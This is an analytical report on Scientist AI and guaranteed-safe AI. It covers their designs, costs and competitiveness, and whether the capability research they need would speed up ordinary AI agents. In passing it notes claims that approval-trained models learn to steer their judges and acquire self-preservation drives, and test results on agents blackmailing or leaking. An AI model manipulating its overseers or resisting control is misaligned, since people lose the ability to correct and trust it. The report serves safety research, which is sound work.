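# How much frontier capability research non-agentic and guaranteed-safe AI would need, and whether it would spread to ordinary AI agents

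## Two designs for safer AI and what it would take for them to compete

Leading AI laboratories now build their systems in roughly the same way. They first train a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text across a large body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to rewarded results, until the model can work as an agent that plans, uses software tools and pursues a goal over many steps. This report calls this recipe the default path.

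Some researchers think the standard way of training AI models is itself the source of danger. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives, including self-preservation, and that training on human approval then rewards the model for steering the people who judge it. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads that work, proposes a system with no goals of its own, which he calls Scientist AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero (2025) reported a technical team of over 15 researchers at the time. A different proposal, guaranteed-safe AI, lets a powerful system act only when there is a quantitative guarantee that the action is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named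 and defined this family of designs. Bengio is one of the paper's seventeen authors, so the two groups of researchers overlap.

Both proposals depend on progress in fields such as prediction, world modelling and theorem proving. That progress might also strengthen the ordinary agents that the proposals are meant to restrain or replace.

Following one request through each design makes them easier to compare. Suppose the operator of a regional power grid expects a line to overload at the evening peak and wants a change to the control settings that prevents it. On the default path, language models do the job directly. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system in which several language-model agents share the work of repairing a grid that has gone outside its limits. One agent uses a power-flow solver to check that the proposed command is well formed and will not crash the simulation, then applies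 it to a simulated copy of the network. Another inspects the result for new violations elsewhere, and the software restores the earlier state if the plan has not improved things. These tests are sensible, but they show only that the change worked in simulation, under the conditions the simulation included. A survey, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), lists several more language-model systems for operating or analysing grids, so a safer design for this work would already have competitors.

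### Scientist AI

The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. In the 2026 paper's notation, a query is a pair (x, y), where y is the statement and x is what to take as given. The answer, Q(y | x), approximates the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that y is true given x and the available evidence. Bengio and colleagues want to train the Predictor so that no signal rewards it for what happens in the world after someone uses its answers.

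The Predictor only estimates probabilities, so ordinary program code, called the scaffold, organises the work on the overloaded line. The scaffold could collect candidate changes from engineers, a conventional optimiser or an AI agent, and send the Predictor a batch of queries about each. These could include how probable it is, given the grid's present state and the proposed change, that the line stays below its rating, or that a neighbouring line trips. A learned component called the Explainer can propose relevant intermediate statements, for instance that a certain relay will react to the new setting, and the system then averages the Predictor's estimates over a sample of them. This is slower than a single pass through the neural network, but Bengio and colleagues expect it to be more coherent, and it gives the operator a trace to read.

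Before the scaffold releases any output, a guardrail compares the risk of releasing it with the risk of releasing nothing. The excess risk is the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing the output would raise the probability of a blackout from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the excess is about 0.69. A rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million gives about the same excess, because for rare events the measure depends on the ratio between the risks, not their size. If the excess passes a chosen threshold, the system returns no prediction and can hand over to a safe fallback.

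The safety argument for this arrangement covers only harm that would arise from goals hidden inside the Predictor. Even without hidden goals, the Predictor can be wrong about a grid operator's ageing transformer if the data contain too little about it. The argument does not cover such errors or misuse by people. Nothing prevents a developer from building the Predictor into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract. The design is also some way from being a product, because they give requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that turns raw sources into training data.

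### Guaranteed-safe AI

The demand for proof goes back to an earlier manifesto, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which proposed that people should require an AI system to supply a proof of safety with each action it recommends, and that secure hardware should block any action without one. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that running it will meet a stated specification. The scheme is attractive because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, while checking a finished one is mechanical, and a checker for the proof language MetaMath needs only 300 lines of Python. People can therefore use a small program they understand to check proofs from a system nobody understands, since no amount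 of intelligence lets a system prove something false.

However, a proof about computer code alone would not cover most of what people want from a power grid. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore split the design into three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. When it finds a proof, it issues a certificate that others can check.

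For the grid operator, the world model would describe how power flows through the network, how the equipment responds to each setting, and how demand might change. The modellers can specify a set of possible household behaviours instead of predicting what every household will do. The specification might state that no line exceeds its thermal rating and that frequency stays within a band. An AI system, possibly a very capable and opaque one, proposes a change to the controls. The verifier then tries to establish that the change meets the specification under every behaviour the model allows. The change goes through if the verifier succeeds. Otherwise the operator keeps the existing controls, even if the change would have been harmless.

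The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one control step a minute and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.9% over a day but about 59% over a year. This is one reason they suggest approving plans for short periods, monitoring the grid for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup controller ready. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that the approach can achieve even this in most of the physical world, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules and accurate data on starting conditions are so hard to obtain. A power grid is easier to model than a living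 cell, since engineers designed it and have modelled it for a long time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities but notes that world models of this kind "remain challenging to construct".

### What each design could compete as

A safer design can compete if it does enough of what users want, soon enough and at a low enough cost compared with the default path, that people would choose it or a government could require it. Tegmark favours a requirement. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he argued that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. Such a law would remove much of the pressure to match the default path on price, but if nobody knew how to build a verified system for some job, that job would go undone.

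How much more capability is needed depends on the job. The least demanding job is probably acting as a guardrail on somebody else's agent. If an ordinary agent proposes the change to the grid's controls, Scientist AI only has to estimate the chance of harm, not find a good change itself. But the guardrail has to improve as agents do. If it understands relays much less well than the agent, it will either miss real dangers or block so much that the operator switches it off.

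A research tool has to produce ideas as well as judge them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want Scientist AI to generate hypotheses and design experiments, and they hope to use it to build even more capable AI more safely. Scientists can discard bad suggestions, so some errors are tolerable. But they will compare the tool with ordinary AI agents that suggest an experiment, write the code for it and run the analysis.

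A verified controller for one domain, such as the grid, has a narrower subject but can tolerate far less error, because no human reviews each output. The world model must be accurate enough for the guarantee to be meaningful, yet loose enough to be sound. The proofs must be finished in time to be useful, and the AI system proposing changes must find ones that are both provable and worth making. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, considers grids and supply chains a good fit in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, because the science is solid and chaotic dynamics do not dominate. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, agreed with critics in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI* that even a single domain would take a massive effort.

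Replacing general agents altogether would take the most work. The replacement would have to write software, negotiate by email, tutor children and do thousands of other things for which nobody has a formal specification. Ammann does not claim that guaranteed-safe AI can do this directly, and she thinks it a poor route to safe chatbots because natural language is too open a domain. She hopes that a common workflow will produce many narrow systems that together handle a wide range of tasks. A sceptic commenting on her reply asked what fraction of economically valuable work that would be, and nobody in the discussion gave a figure. Omohundro answered the sceptics differently, arguing that a powerful AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem humans want solved. That seems right for problems that somebody has stated formally, but the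 dispute is about how many other problems people would be willing to give up solving with AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is among the better-known criticisms, broadly favours using AI to write verified software but calls it "uncompetitive" as a substitute for generally capable AI.

Scientist AI is in a similar position. LawZero describes it as an alternative to today's agentic systems, but the uses LawZero names in the same statement are overseeing agents, speeding up scientific discovery and studying the risks of AI. People could adopt it for all three and still use ordinary agents widely.

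### Who pays for the first system

Dalrymple and colleagues claim in their introduction that guaranteed-safe AI could plausibly deliver its guarantees while remaining competitive with systems that have none. Their main economic argument is that developers can spread the cost of a specification and a verification method by reusing them for successive models. Developers have a reason to skip any safety measure that is expensive to apply. Thorough testing is expensive, and they presumably have to pay for it again with every new model.

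Their point can be expressed algebraically. Let F be the cost of building the world model, the specification and the verification tools for a domain, m the cost of checking one more AI system against them, and e the cost of testing one system thoroughly. Over n systems, verification costs F/n + m per system, compared with e for testing. Verification is cheaper once n is greater than F/(e − m), provided m is less than e. The extra cost of safety therefore falls as more systems are checked, and may eventually become a saving.

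The structure of the argument is sound, and reuse is normal in engineering, but the argument makes verification look better than it is in a few ways. The n systems have to share a domain, since a model of the grid doesn't help screen DNA orders. The grid also changes, so someone has to keep paying to maintain the model. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann recommends running evaluations on top of the guarantees, so the operator would not save all of e. She also grants that specifications will be conservative, at least at first, and will leave some performance unused. That loss recurs every day the controller runs, and spreading F over more systems doesn't reduce it.

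The sceptic can reply more simply that somebody must still pay for the first system. At n = 1 the buyer pays all of F, while a rival on the default path can install a language-model agent this year. Dalrymple and colleagues attach the same condition to their own argument, saying that the marginal cost becomes low once satisfactory specifications exist and verification methods scale. When they wrote, they judged that strong guarantees imposed "a very high burden" even for relatively simple properties of software, because the work takes highly specialised labour. Tegmark and Omohundro called the effort behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel verified largely by hand, "gargantuan". A commenter on Ammann's reply, who had attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, called the agenda vaporware and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this unfair to a programme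 less than a year old, but agreed that no compelling demonstration existed yet.

The defenders reply that AI will bring F down. Dalrymple and colleagues expect trained systems to automate much of the proving, and Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write the models and specifications. At least one funder, Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, has acted on a similar expectation. It cancelled its own machine-learning effort because it thought frontier laboratories would supply the capability. If the defenders are right, a verified grid controller could become affordable fairly soon. But the expense will have moved from hand-written proofs to research on more capable AI, and a model that is better at mathematics or at predicting physical systems may also be useful to people building ordinary agents. How much general capability research does each part of these designs need, and who else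 would benefit from it?

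## When capability research for a safer design helps the default path

Research on a safer design can help ordinary AI agents even if nobody intends it to. Suppose LawZero trained a Predictor that forecast power grid failures much better than today's models do. Another laboratory could copy the training method to pretrain its next agent. If LawZero released the trained model or the dataset, a developer could build on those files and skip most of the work. A laboratory with access to neither would still learn that such a forecaster is possible, which may be enough to get a rival project funded. A grid company could also make its existing agent more useful, without changing the agent itself, by connecting it to the Predictor so that it checks its plans before acting.

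Different things block each of these four routes. Copying a method requires a publication or an employee who changes jobs, as well as researchers good enough to reproduce the result. Reusing a model requires access to its weights but much less skill. A developer that wants customers or donors will find it almost impossible to hide the fact that something works. Tools, including the modelling languages and proof software that guaranteed-safe AI needs, only help agents that are good enough to use them. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore blocks reuse but does little to block the other three routes.

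Safety research has helped the default path before. Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 because he saw it as a first step towards harder safety problems. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and the method is now a standard part of the default path.

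### Gaining ground and speeding things up

Two people can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether a project was a good idea. The project may have helped the safer design gain on the default path while also making dangerous agents arrive sooner, and the two people may be judging it by different effects.

Nielsen (2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Differential progress*, Bostrom argued there that the best way to influence technology is to slow the harmful kinds and hasten those that reduce the harm. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually, which answers the worry in the introductory essay *Differential technological development* that the effort is futile because people will eventually build whatever is feasible.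 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) therefore focuses on when people develop a technology, who develops it and in what context.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a principle for governments and funders. They recommend bringing forward three kinds of technology that reduce risk: defences, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes. They model this on climate policy, in which governments have given low-emission technology a head start. Scientist AI could be a safety technology when it works as a guardrail on someone else's agent, and a substitute when people use it instead of an agent. The principle only works if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. The paper concludes that both are "sometimes viable", and the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps that wording.

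The comparison with low-emission technology is rather favourable to safer AI designs, though, because a better predictor may make an AI agent much more capable, whereas a better solar panel does little to improve a coal plant.

### An illustration in months

Suppose a project produces an advance *a* months earlier than it would otherwise have happened. The safer design can use a share *s* of that time, so it arrives *a* × *s* months sooner, while the default path can use a share *t* and arrives *a* × *t* months sooner. The safer design therefore gains *a*(*s* − *t*) months on the default path.

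Suppose one team builds a theorem prover that frontier laboratories would have built anyway in 6 months. Both the safer design and ordinary agents use most of this advance. Suppose another team builds a language for describing physical systems that nobody else would have built for 36 months. The safer design can benefit from it for only half of that time because the design still lacks other parts, and ordinary agents have little use for the language.

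| | Theorem prover | Modelling language |
|---|---|---|
| Months brought forward (*a*) | 6 | 36 |
| Share the safer design can use (*s*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share the default path can use (*t*) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Safer design arrives sooner by | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| Default path arrives sooner by | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Safer design gains on the default path | 1.8 months | 14.4 months |

Both projects bring ordinary agents forward by 3.6 months, so they are equally good on the absolute question, but the modelling language is eight times as good on the relative one.

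A common defence of capability research is that somebody else was about to do it anyway. If that is true, *a* is small, which shrinks the harm and the benefit in the same proportion. The safer design gains (*s* − *t*)/*t* months for each month by which the research hastens ordinary agents, and this ratio doesn't depend on *a*. With the illustrative numbers used here, the prover gains half a month for each month, and it would still gain half a month if nobody else were going to build it for ten years. The defence is therefore a reason to think a project unimportant, but not a reason to think it good.

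The model leaves out a lot, including that catching up partway with the default path may be worth little unless the safer design arrives in time. Suppose dangerous agents are due in 40 months and the safer design in 50. The prover project brings the agents forward to 36.4 months and the safer design to 44.6, so the danger comes sooner and the safer design is still more than eight months late. After the modelling-language project, the safer design arrives in 32 months, more than four months before the agents. If the original gap had been one month, the prover project would have been enough to get the safer design there first.

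A verified grid controller needs a world model, a specification and a verifier, and it can't start work until all three are ready. If the world model will be finished last, a better prover does not bring the controller forward at all. Then *s* is zero while *t* is still 0.6, and the safer design loses 3.6 months relative to the default path instead of gaining 1.8. The same research can therefore be harmful early in a programme and helpful later, once the other parts exist.

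The model also counts a design as having arrived once it is ready, but the design protects nobody until people use it. An operator who finds the verified controller too cautious and keeps the language-model agent does not benefit from the 14.4 months.

Finally, faster arrival may be harmful in itself, because legislators and other safety researchers also lose time. We can account for this with a weight, which is the harm from each month of earlier arrival divided by the benefit of a month of relative gain. With a weight of 1, the prover scores 1.8 − 3.6 = −1.8 and the modelling language scores 14.4 − 3.6 = 10.8. A project is beneficial overall only if *s*/*t* is greater than 1 plus the weight. The prover's ratio is 1.5, so the weight must be below 0.5. The modelling language's ratio is 5, so any weight below 4 is enough. People who disagree about how bad a faster timeline is could therefore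 still agree about the modelling language.

### What benchmark scores can tell us

Nobody can observe *a*, *s* or *t* directly, so they have to be estimated. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that machine learning researchers should measure how much safety research also speeds up general AI, instead of relying on intuition. They called this danger "capabilities externalities". One of their examples was anomaly detection, in which an image classifier notices that an input is unlike anything in its training data. Classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet, a standard image test, also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher can claim a safety improvement just by building a better classifier. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted methods that detect anomalies better than a classifier's accuracy would predict.

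Both designs considered here would fare badly by their standard. They counted general prediction, state estimation, reasoning, planning and research as general capabilities, which covers most of what the Predictor does and a good part of what guaranteed-safe AI needs. They also advised against teaching a system consequentialist ethics by building better predictive world models, because of the likely spillover. They allowed that there would be more reason to accept such capability gains if safety progress became impossible without them, but they thought plenty of safety research was available that didn't have this problem.

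Hendrycks also worked on a larger study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. The researchers collected the scores of 27 base models (pretrained only) and 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. Finally, they ranked the same models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and computed the correlation between the rankings.

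For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For chat models they found:

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethical norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Conversation quality, as a proxy for human preference (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
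| Difficult science questions, used in research on supervising strong AI (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating a user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and training compute. They call it "safetywashing" when a capability gain is presented as progress on safety. The figure for weapons knowledge is negative because the benchmark gives a higher score to a model that knows less.

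Ren and colleagues' result on calibration matters most for Scientist AI. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They found that a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1% with the accuracy of chat models, while the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, had a correlation of 95.5%. To see why the two differ, suppose a power line overloads on 30% of evenings. One model forecasts 30% every evening. Another forecasts 90% on a third of evenings and 0% on the rest, and the line overloads at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.03 (lower is better). The whole improvement comes from better information about the grid, which an ordinary agent could also use. Bengio and colleagues want a Predictor that is well calibrated, and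 research on that alone might help ordinary agents very little. But the Predictor also needs extensive knowledge, which is much harder to keep separate from general capability.

These correlations do not estimate *t*, however. They show whether more capable models score better on a safety test, whereas a spillover runs from safety work to more capable agents. Truthfulness scores could rise with every new model even if a particular technique for improving truthfulness did nothing for agents. And a modelling language might have no correlation with any existing benchmark but still give agents an ability they lacked. I think the correlations are better evidence about *a*. If a property improves whenever laboratories scale up their models, a project devoted to it probably brings it forward by only a short time. Ren and colleagues make a similar point when they advise safety researchers to work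 on problems that will survive scaling.

Later work also suggests that the 2024 figures shouldn't be relied on too heavily. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe, much as a guardrail would. Its headline score correlated at +0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that models correctly judged safe correlated at only +0.16. Spotting danger thus seems to depend on general knowledge much more than avoiding false alarms does, though this finding is based on 20 models. The headline score is also an imperfect measure, since a program that always answers "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

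Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge's measure of false alarms and a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. On a separate test, models with more general knowledge were less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an analysis of 56 benchmarks, reports that tests of the same capability rank models in similar ways, but tests that share a safety label often do not. No single number therefore describes how closely "safety" follows capability, though the safety tests may still be sound, since a concept like safety may have many parts.

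### Whether small contributions matter

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that safety researchers worry too much about advancing capabilities. He thinks safety work adds little to total capability progress because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and extra effort brings diminishing returns. He also thinks that RLHF mattered less to AI companies than people assume, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable.

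A commenter on the post disagreed sharply, crediting RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the chat format and free public access mattered more, and that people would have noticed sooner or later how good language models had become. On his account, the largest spillover came from showing the public what language models could do, and RLHF had little to do with it.

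The closest thing to a test was a comparison of two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano said the comparisons he had seen showed real but modest differences. Another commenter pointed out that the two models may have had different pretraining data, in which case comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The first commenter pointed instead to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. This evidence is weaker because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and others thought Microsoft had simply used poor data.

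The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than their tone suggests. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and his critic guessed eight to sixteen. Those guesses were for a whole product launch. For his own work on RLHF and early language models, Christiano's "wild" guess was an acceleration of a few tenths of a percent over 2017 to 2020, or a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). Compared with that, the 3.6 months in the invented cases looks far too large for an ordinary research project.

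This is a good argument against treating every safety paper with a useful side effect as a disaster, but it is weaker as a rule for a whole research community. If a hundred people each had an effect of 0.3%, and the effects simply added up, they would take more than a year off those four years. Diminishing returns would reduce that figure, but a funder choosing a policy for many projects can't ignore their combined effect just because each project's effect is small.

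Another commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". That is right, but it applies to the harms too. His position requires a large *s*/*t*, meaning that safety researchers must have gained more from having RLHF early than AI companies did. This is plausible, because in 2017 the safety field was tiny and had few working methods. Christiano gives reasons to believe that they gained more, but he doesn't measure it.

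Christiano also argues that holding a method back creates an overhang. Progress is slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once somebody uses the method, so most of the delay disappears. If so, *a* × *t* overstates how much sooner dangerous agents arrive. One reader replied that a delay would still be valuable if people used it to decide not to rush. The overhang argument seems stronger for methods that companies will soon find anyway than for something like the modelling language, which nobody else would build for years.

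Christiano defends small capability gains that come incidentally from safety research, but Scientist AI and guaranteed-safe AI need gains large enough to compete with the default path. If the advances they produce are too small to matter to the rest of the field, they are probably also too small to make the designs competitive, unless most of the capability comes from elsewhere. If the advances are large, their developers can't argue that the spillover is negligible because the field is so big. They have to show that the advances are much more useful to the safer design than to anyone else, which could easily be true of one component and false of another.

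## Training a predictor that explains what people write

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to write what people would write, including their mistakes. The Scientist AI Predictor would learn from the same kind of text but use it as evidence to estimate which statements are true. Bengio and colleagues want to rewrite the text as a list of claims and observations, add hidden statements that might explain the claims, and train a neural network to give probabilities to all of them.

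A small example shows how the two kinds of training differ. Suppose engineers disagree about whether a type of relay trips too early, and let X be the statement that it does. X has a prior probability of 0.3. An engineer who writes about the relay asserts X with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.4 if X is false. In 100 such cases, X is true in 30, and the engineer asserts it in 24 of those. X is false in the other 70, and the engineer asserts it in 28 of those. A model that imitates engineers will therefore assert X 52% of the time. But only 24 of those 52 assertions are correct, so the posterior probability of X after reading one assertion is 24/52, or about 46%.

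If more engineers assert X independently, both numbers rise, but they rise towards different limits:

| Engineers who have asserted X | Chance that the next engineer asserts X | Probability that X is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 30% |
| 1 | 58% | 46% |
| 2 | 65% | 63% |
| 3 | 71% | 77% |
| 5 | 77% | 93% |

The imitator's figure, in the middle column, never passes 80%, because engineers fail to assert X a fifth of the time even when it is true. It is always 0.4 plus 0.4 times the posterior, so a model that predicted engineers perfectly would have to track the posterior in some form. A good ordinary language model may already contain much of the knowledge that the Predictor needs, but users have no reliable way to ask it about the relays themselves instead of what engineers would say about them.

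### Rewriting text as claims

The first stage, contextualisation, sorts the training data into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act records what a named source said, where, and when. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The record is true because the society did write that, and the Predictor can learn from it without accepting the claim. Greetings and expressions of taste are neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true, so the dataset can include them as communication acts.

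*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) proposes doing this to all the data that frontier models train on, treating even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. This conservative default makes sense because labeling a real measurement as somebody's claim is the less harmful mistake. The Predictor loses some evidence, whereas if the software labels a false claim as a measurement, the Predictor treats a falsehood as certain and adjusts everything else to fit.

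Some of the necessary tools already exist, such as web archives that store addresses and dates, and language models that can pick claims out of a document. But the 2026 paper doesn't give a finished algorithm for the whole process, so somebody still has to decide how the system should treat a novel's narrator, a sarcastic review, or a news story quoting a minister who is paraphrasing a report. The system also needs to distinguish independent sources from copies. If the second engineer only repeated the first, the posterior should stay at 46% instead of rising to 63%.

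The amount of extra computation depends mostly on how good the rewriting model has to be. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens (fragments of text) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, while running it takes about 2N for each token it reads or writes. Suppose the rewriting model is a tenth of the Predictor's size and writes 1.5 tokens for each one it reads. Rewriting then adds about 8% to the computation for ordinary training, and training on the longer text adds another 50%. If the rewriting model has to be as large as the Predictor, rewriting alone adds 83%.

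A developer would also have to pay for pretraining from scratch, because Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. They think experiments that start from one would still be informative. LawZero planned to begin with open-source models, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

### The fact behind the claim

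If nearly every record has the form "source S claimed X", the Predictor gets little training in judging whether X is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that the hidden statements used to explain each recorded claim include "X is true". They can also include other explanations, such as that the engineer works for a rival manufacturer. Training then adjusts the probability of X along with the probability of the claim, so the Predictor has to estimate how likely it is that the engineer was right.

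They assume that hidden facts will usually beat other explanations, because one fact can explain many claims. Suppose ten engineers all assert X. If each independently had a 52% chance of asserting it, the probability that all ten would do so is about 0.14%. If a single hidden fact lies behind their assertions, the probability is about 3.2%, some 22 times higher. The intended prior favours short descriptions of the world, so it penalises the extra variable, but the improvement in fit can outweigh that penalty many times over if the variable also explains bench tests, translated manuals and repair bills.

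However, claims alone can't show which value of the hidden variable means "true". Suppose the prior of X were 0.7 and engineers were perverse, asserting X with probability 0.4 when it is true and 0.8 when it is false. They would still assert it 52% of the time. The chance that two engineers both assert it is 30.4% under either explanation, and the two explanations also give the same probabilities for any larger number of engineers. A Predictor trained only on claims could learn the perverse explanation, fit the data perfectly and answer every question about relays backwards.

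Statisticians usually break such ties with a few cases where they know the answer, such as relays that somebody has tested. Bengio and colleagues also have direct observations in their data, but they rely on language too, through what they call semantic anchoring. The same words name both the hidden fact and the content of the claim, and "X is true" has to fit with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements across the whole dataset.

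Anchoring makes a complete reversal unlikely, but a subtler error is harder to rule out: the statement "X is true" might come to mean something like "competent engineers accept X". That reading would fit most of the data about as well, but it would be wrong where competent engineers are mistaken, which is where a scientific tool would be most valuable. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he named this kind of drift in meaning. He said he had arguments that it shouldn't happen but could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the hidden statements mean what a normal language model would take them to mean. That test should catch bizarre meanings, but it could miss a confusion between truth and expert opinion if normal language models share it.

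The 2026 paper proposes some better-targeted tests. One uses pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about the fact or about what people say. Another uses questions about facts in fields where the training data contained almost only claims. The paper reports no results from either test.

### Checking answers against one another

Nobody can check the Predictor's answers against the true posterior, because calculating it exactly would mean weighing every possible model of the world. But the training software can check the answers against each other. Suppose the Predictor gives X a probability of 0.3. It gives an engineer asserting X a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.52 overall, and it gives X a probability of 0.6 once the engineer has asserted it. The probability that X is true and the engineer asserts it is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 calculated one way and 0.52 × 0.6 = 0.312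 calculated the other way. These should be equal, so training can penalise the difference even though nobody knows whether X is true.

Bengio and colleagues describe removing such inconsistencies as the driving force of training. They require an objective that reaches zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question. They sketch its general form, but the formula still has to be designed. It will have to work with a tiny sample of the possible checks, since even 50 yes-or-no statements have about 10¹⁵ combinations of truth values. It also can't rely on consistency alone, because the story about perverse engineers is fully consistent.

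The suggested prior is also hard to implement. It makes a world model exponentially less probable as its description gets longer, and no computer can calculate it exactly over all possible programs. In practice, the network's architecture and starting weights will influence which explanations it favours, and it is hard to tell how closely this matches the paper's prior.

### Explanations that the Predictor can score

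Suppose a grid operator asks how likely a neighbouring line is to overload tonight. The network's quick answer might be 3%. The Explainer could then propose X, the statement that the relay trips early. The Predictor puts the chance of an overload at 20% if X is true and 2% if it is false. Since X has a posterior probability of 46%, the weighted average is about 10%, which is higher than the quick answer because that answer gave too little weight to the relay.

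The Explainer is useful only because a real network answers some questions better than others. If the Predictor were perfectly consistent, the average would be the same whichever intermediate statement the Explainer chose. Bengio and colleagues compare the Explainer's proposals to the sketch of a proof, which can make people much more confident in a conjecture than they would be from considering the conjecture alone.

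Bengio and colleagues also expect this arrangement to make explanations reflect how the model reaches its answers. An ordinary reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, but the answer need not depend on what it wrote. In Scientist AI, each step of the explanation has a probability that affects the final probability. An explanation that does not support the answer will tend to produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. They acknowledge that this does not catch reasoning the network never puts into words.

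The better answers take more computing. With 20 intermediate statements there are over a million combinations of truth values, so the system has to sample them. In the relay example, 100 samples would give the overload risk to within about one percentage point. If each explanation in a harder problem had five statements, 100 samples would take roughly 500 evaluations by the Predictor instead of one. That is practical for an operator planning the evening's settings, but it could be a heavy computing load for a guardrail that has to check every step of a fast-moving agent.

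Rare dangers are even harder. If a hidden fault has a probability of 1 in 1,000 but would certainly cause a blackout, 100 ordinary samples will miss it about 90% of the time. Statisticians deal with this by sampling rare cases more often and then correcting for the oversampling. But to do this, the Explainer would first need to be good at thinking of faults nobody had asked about, which is close to the ability people want from a scientific research tool.

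### Learning to propose explanations

Searching from scratch for good explanations for every question would make an Explainer slow. Amortised inference does most of the computation in advance, by training a network on many questions so that it can quickly propose likely explanations for a new one. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are one way to train it. They build an explanation step by step and learn to produce each complete explanation with probability proportional to its score.

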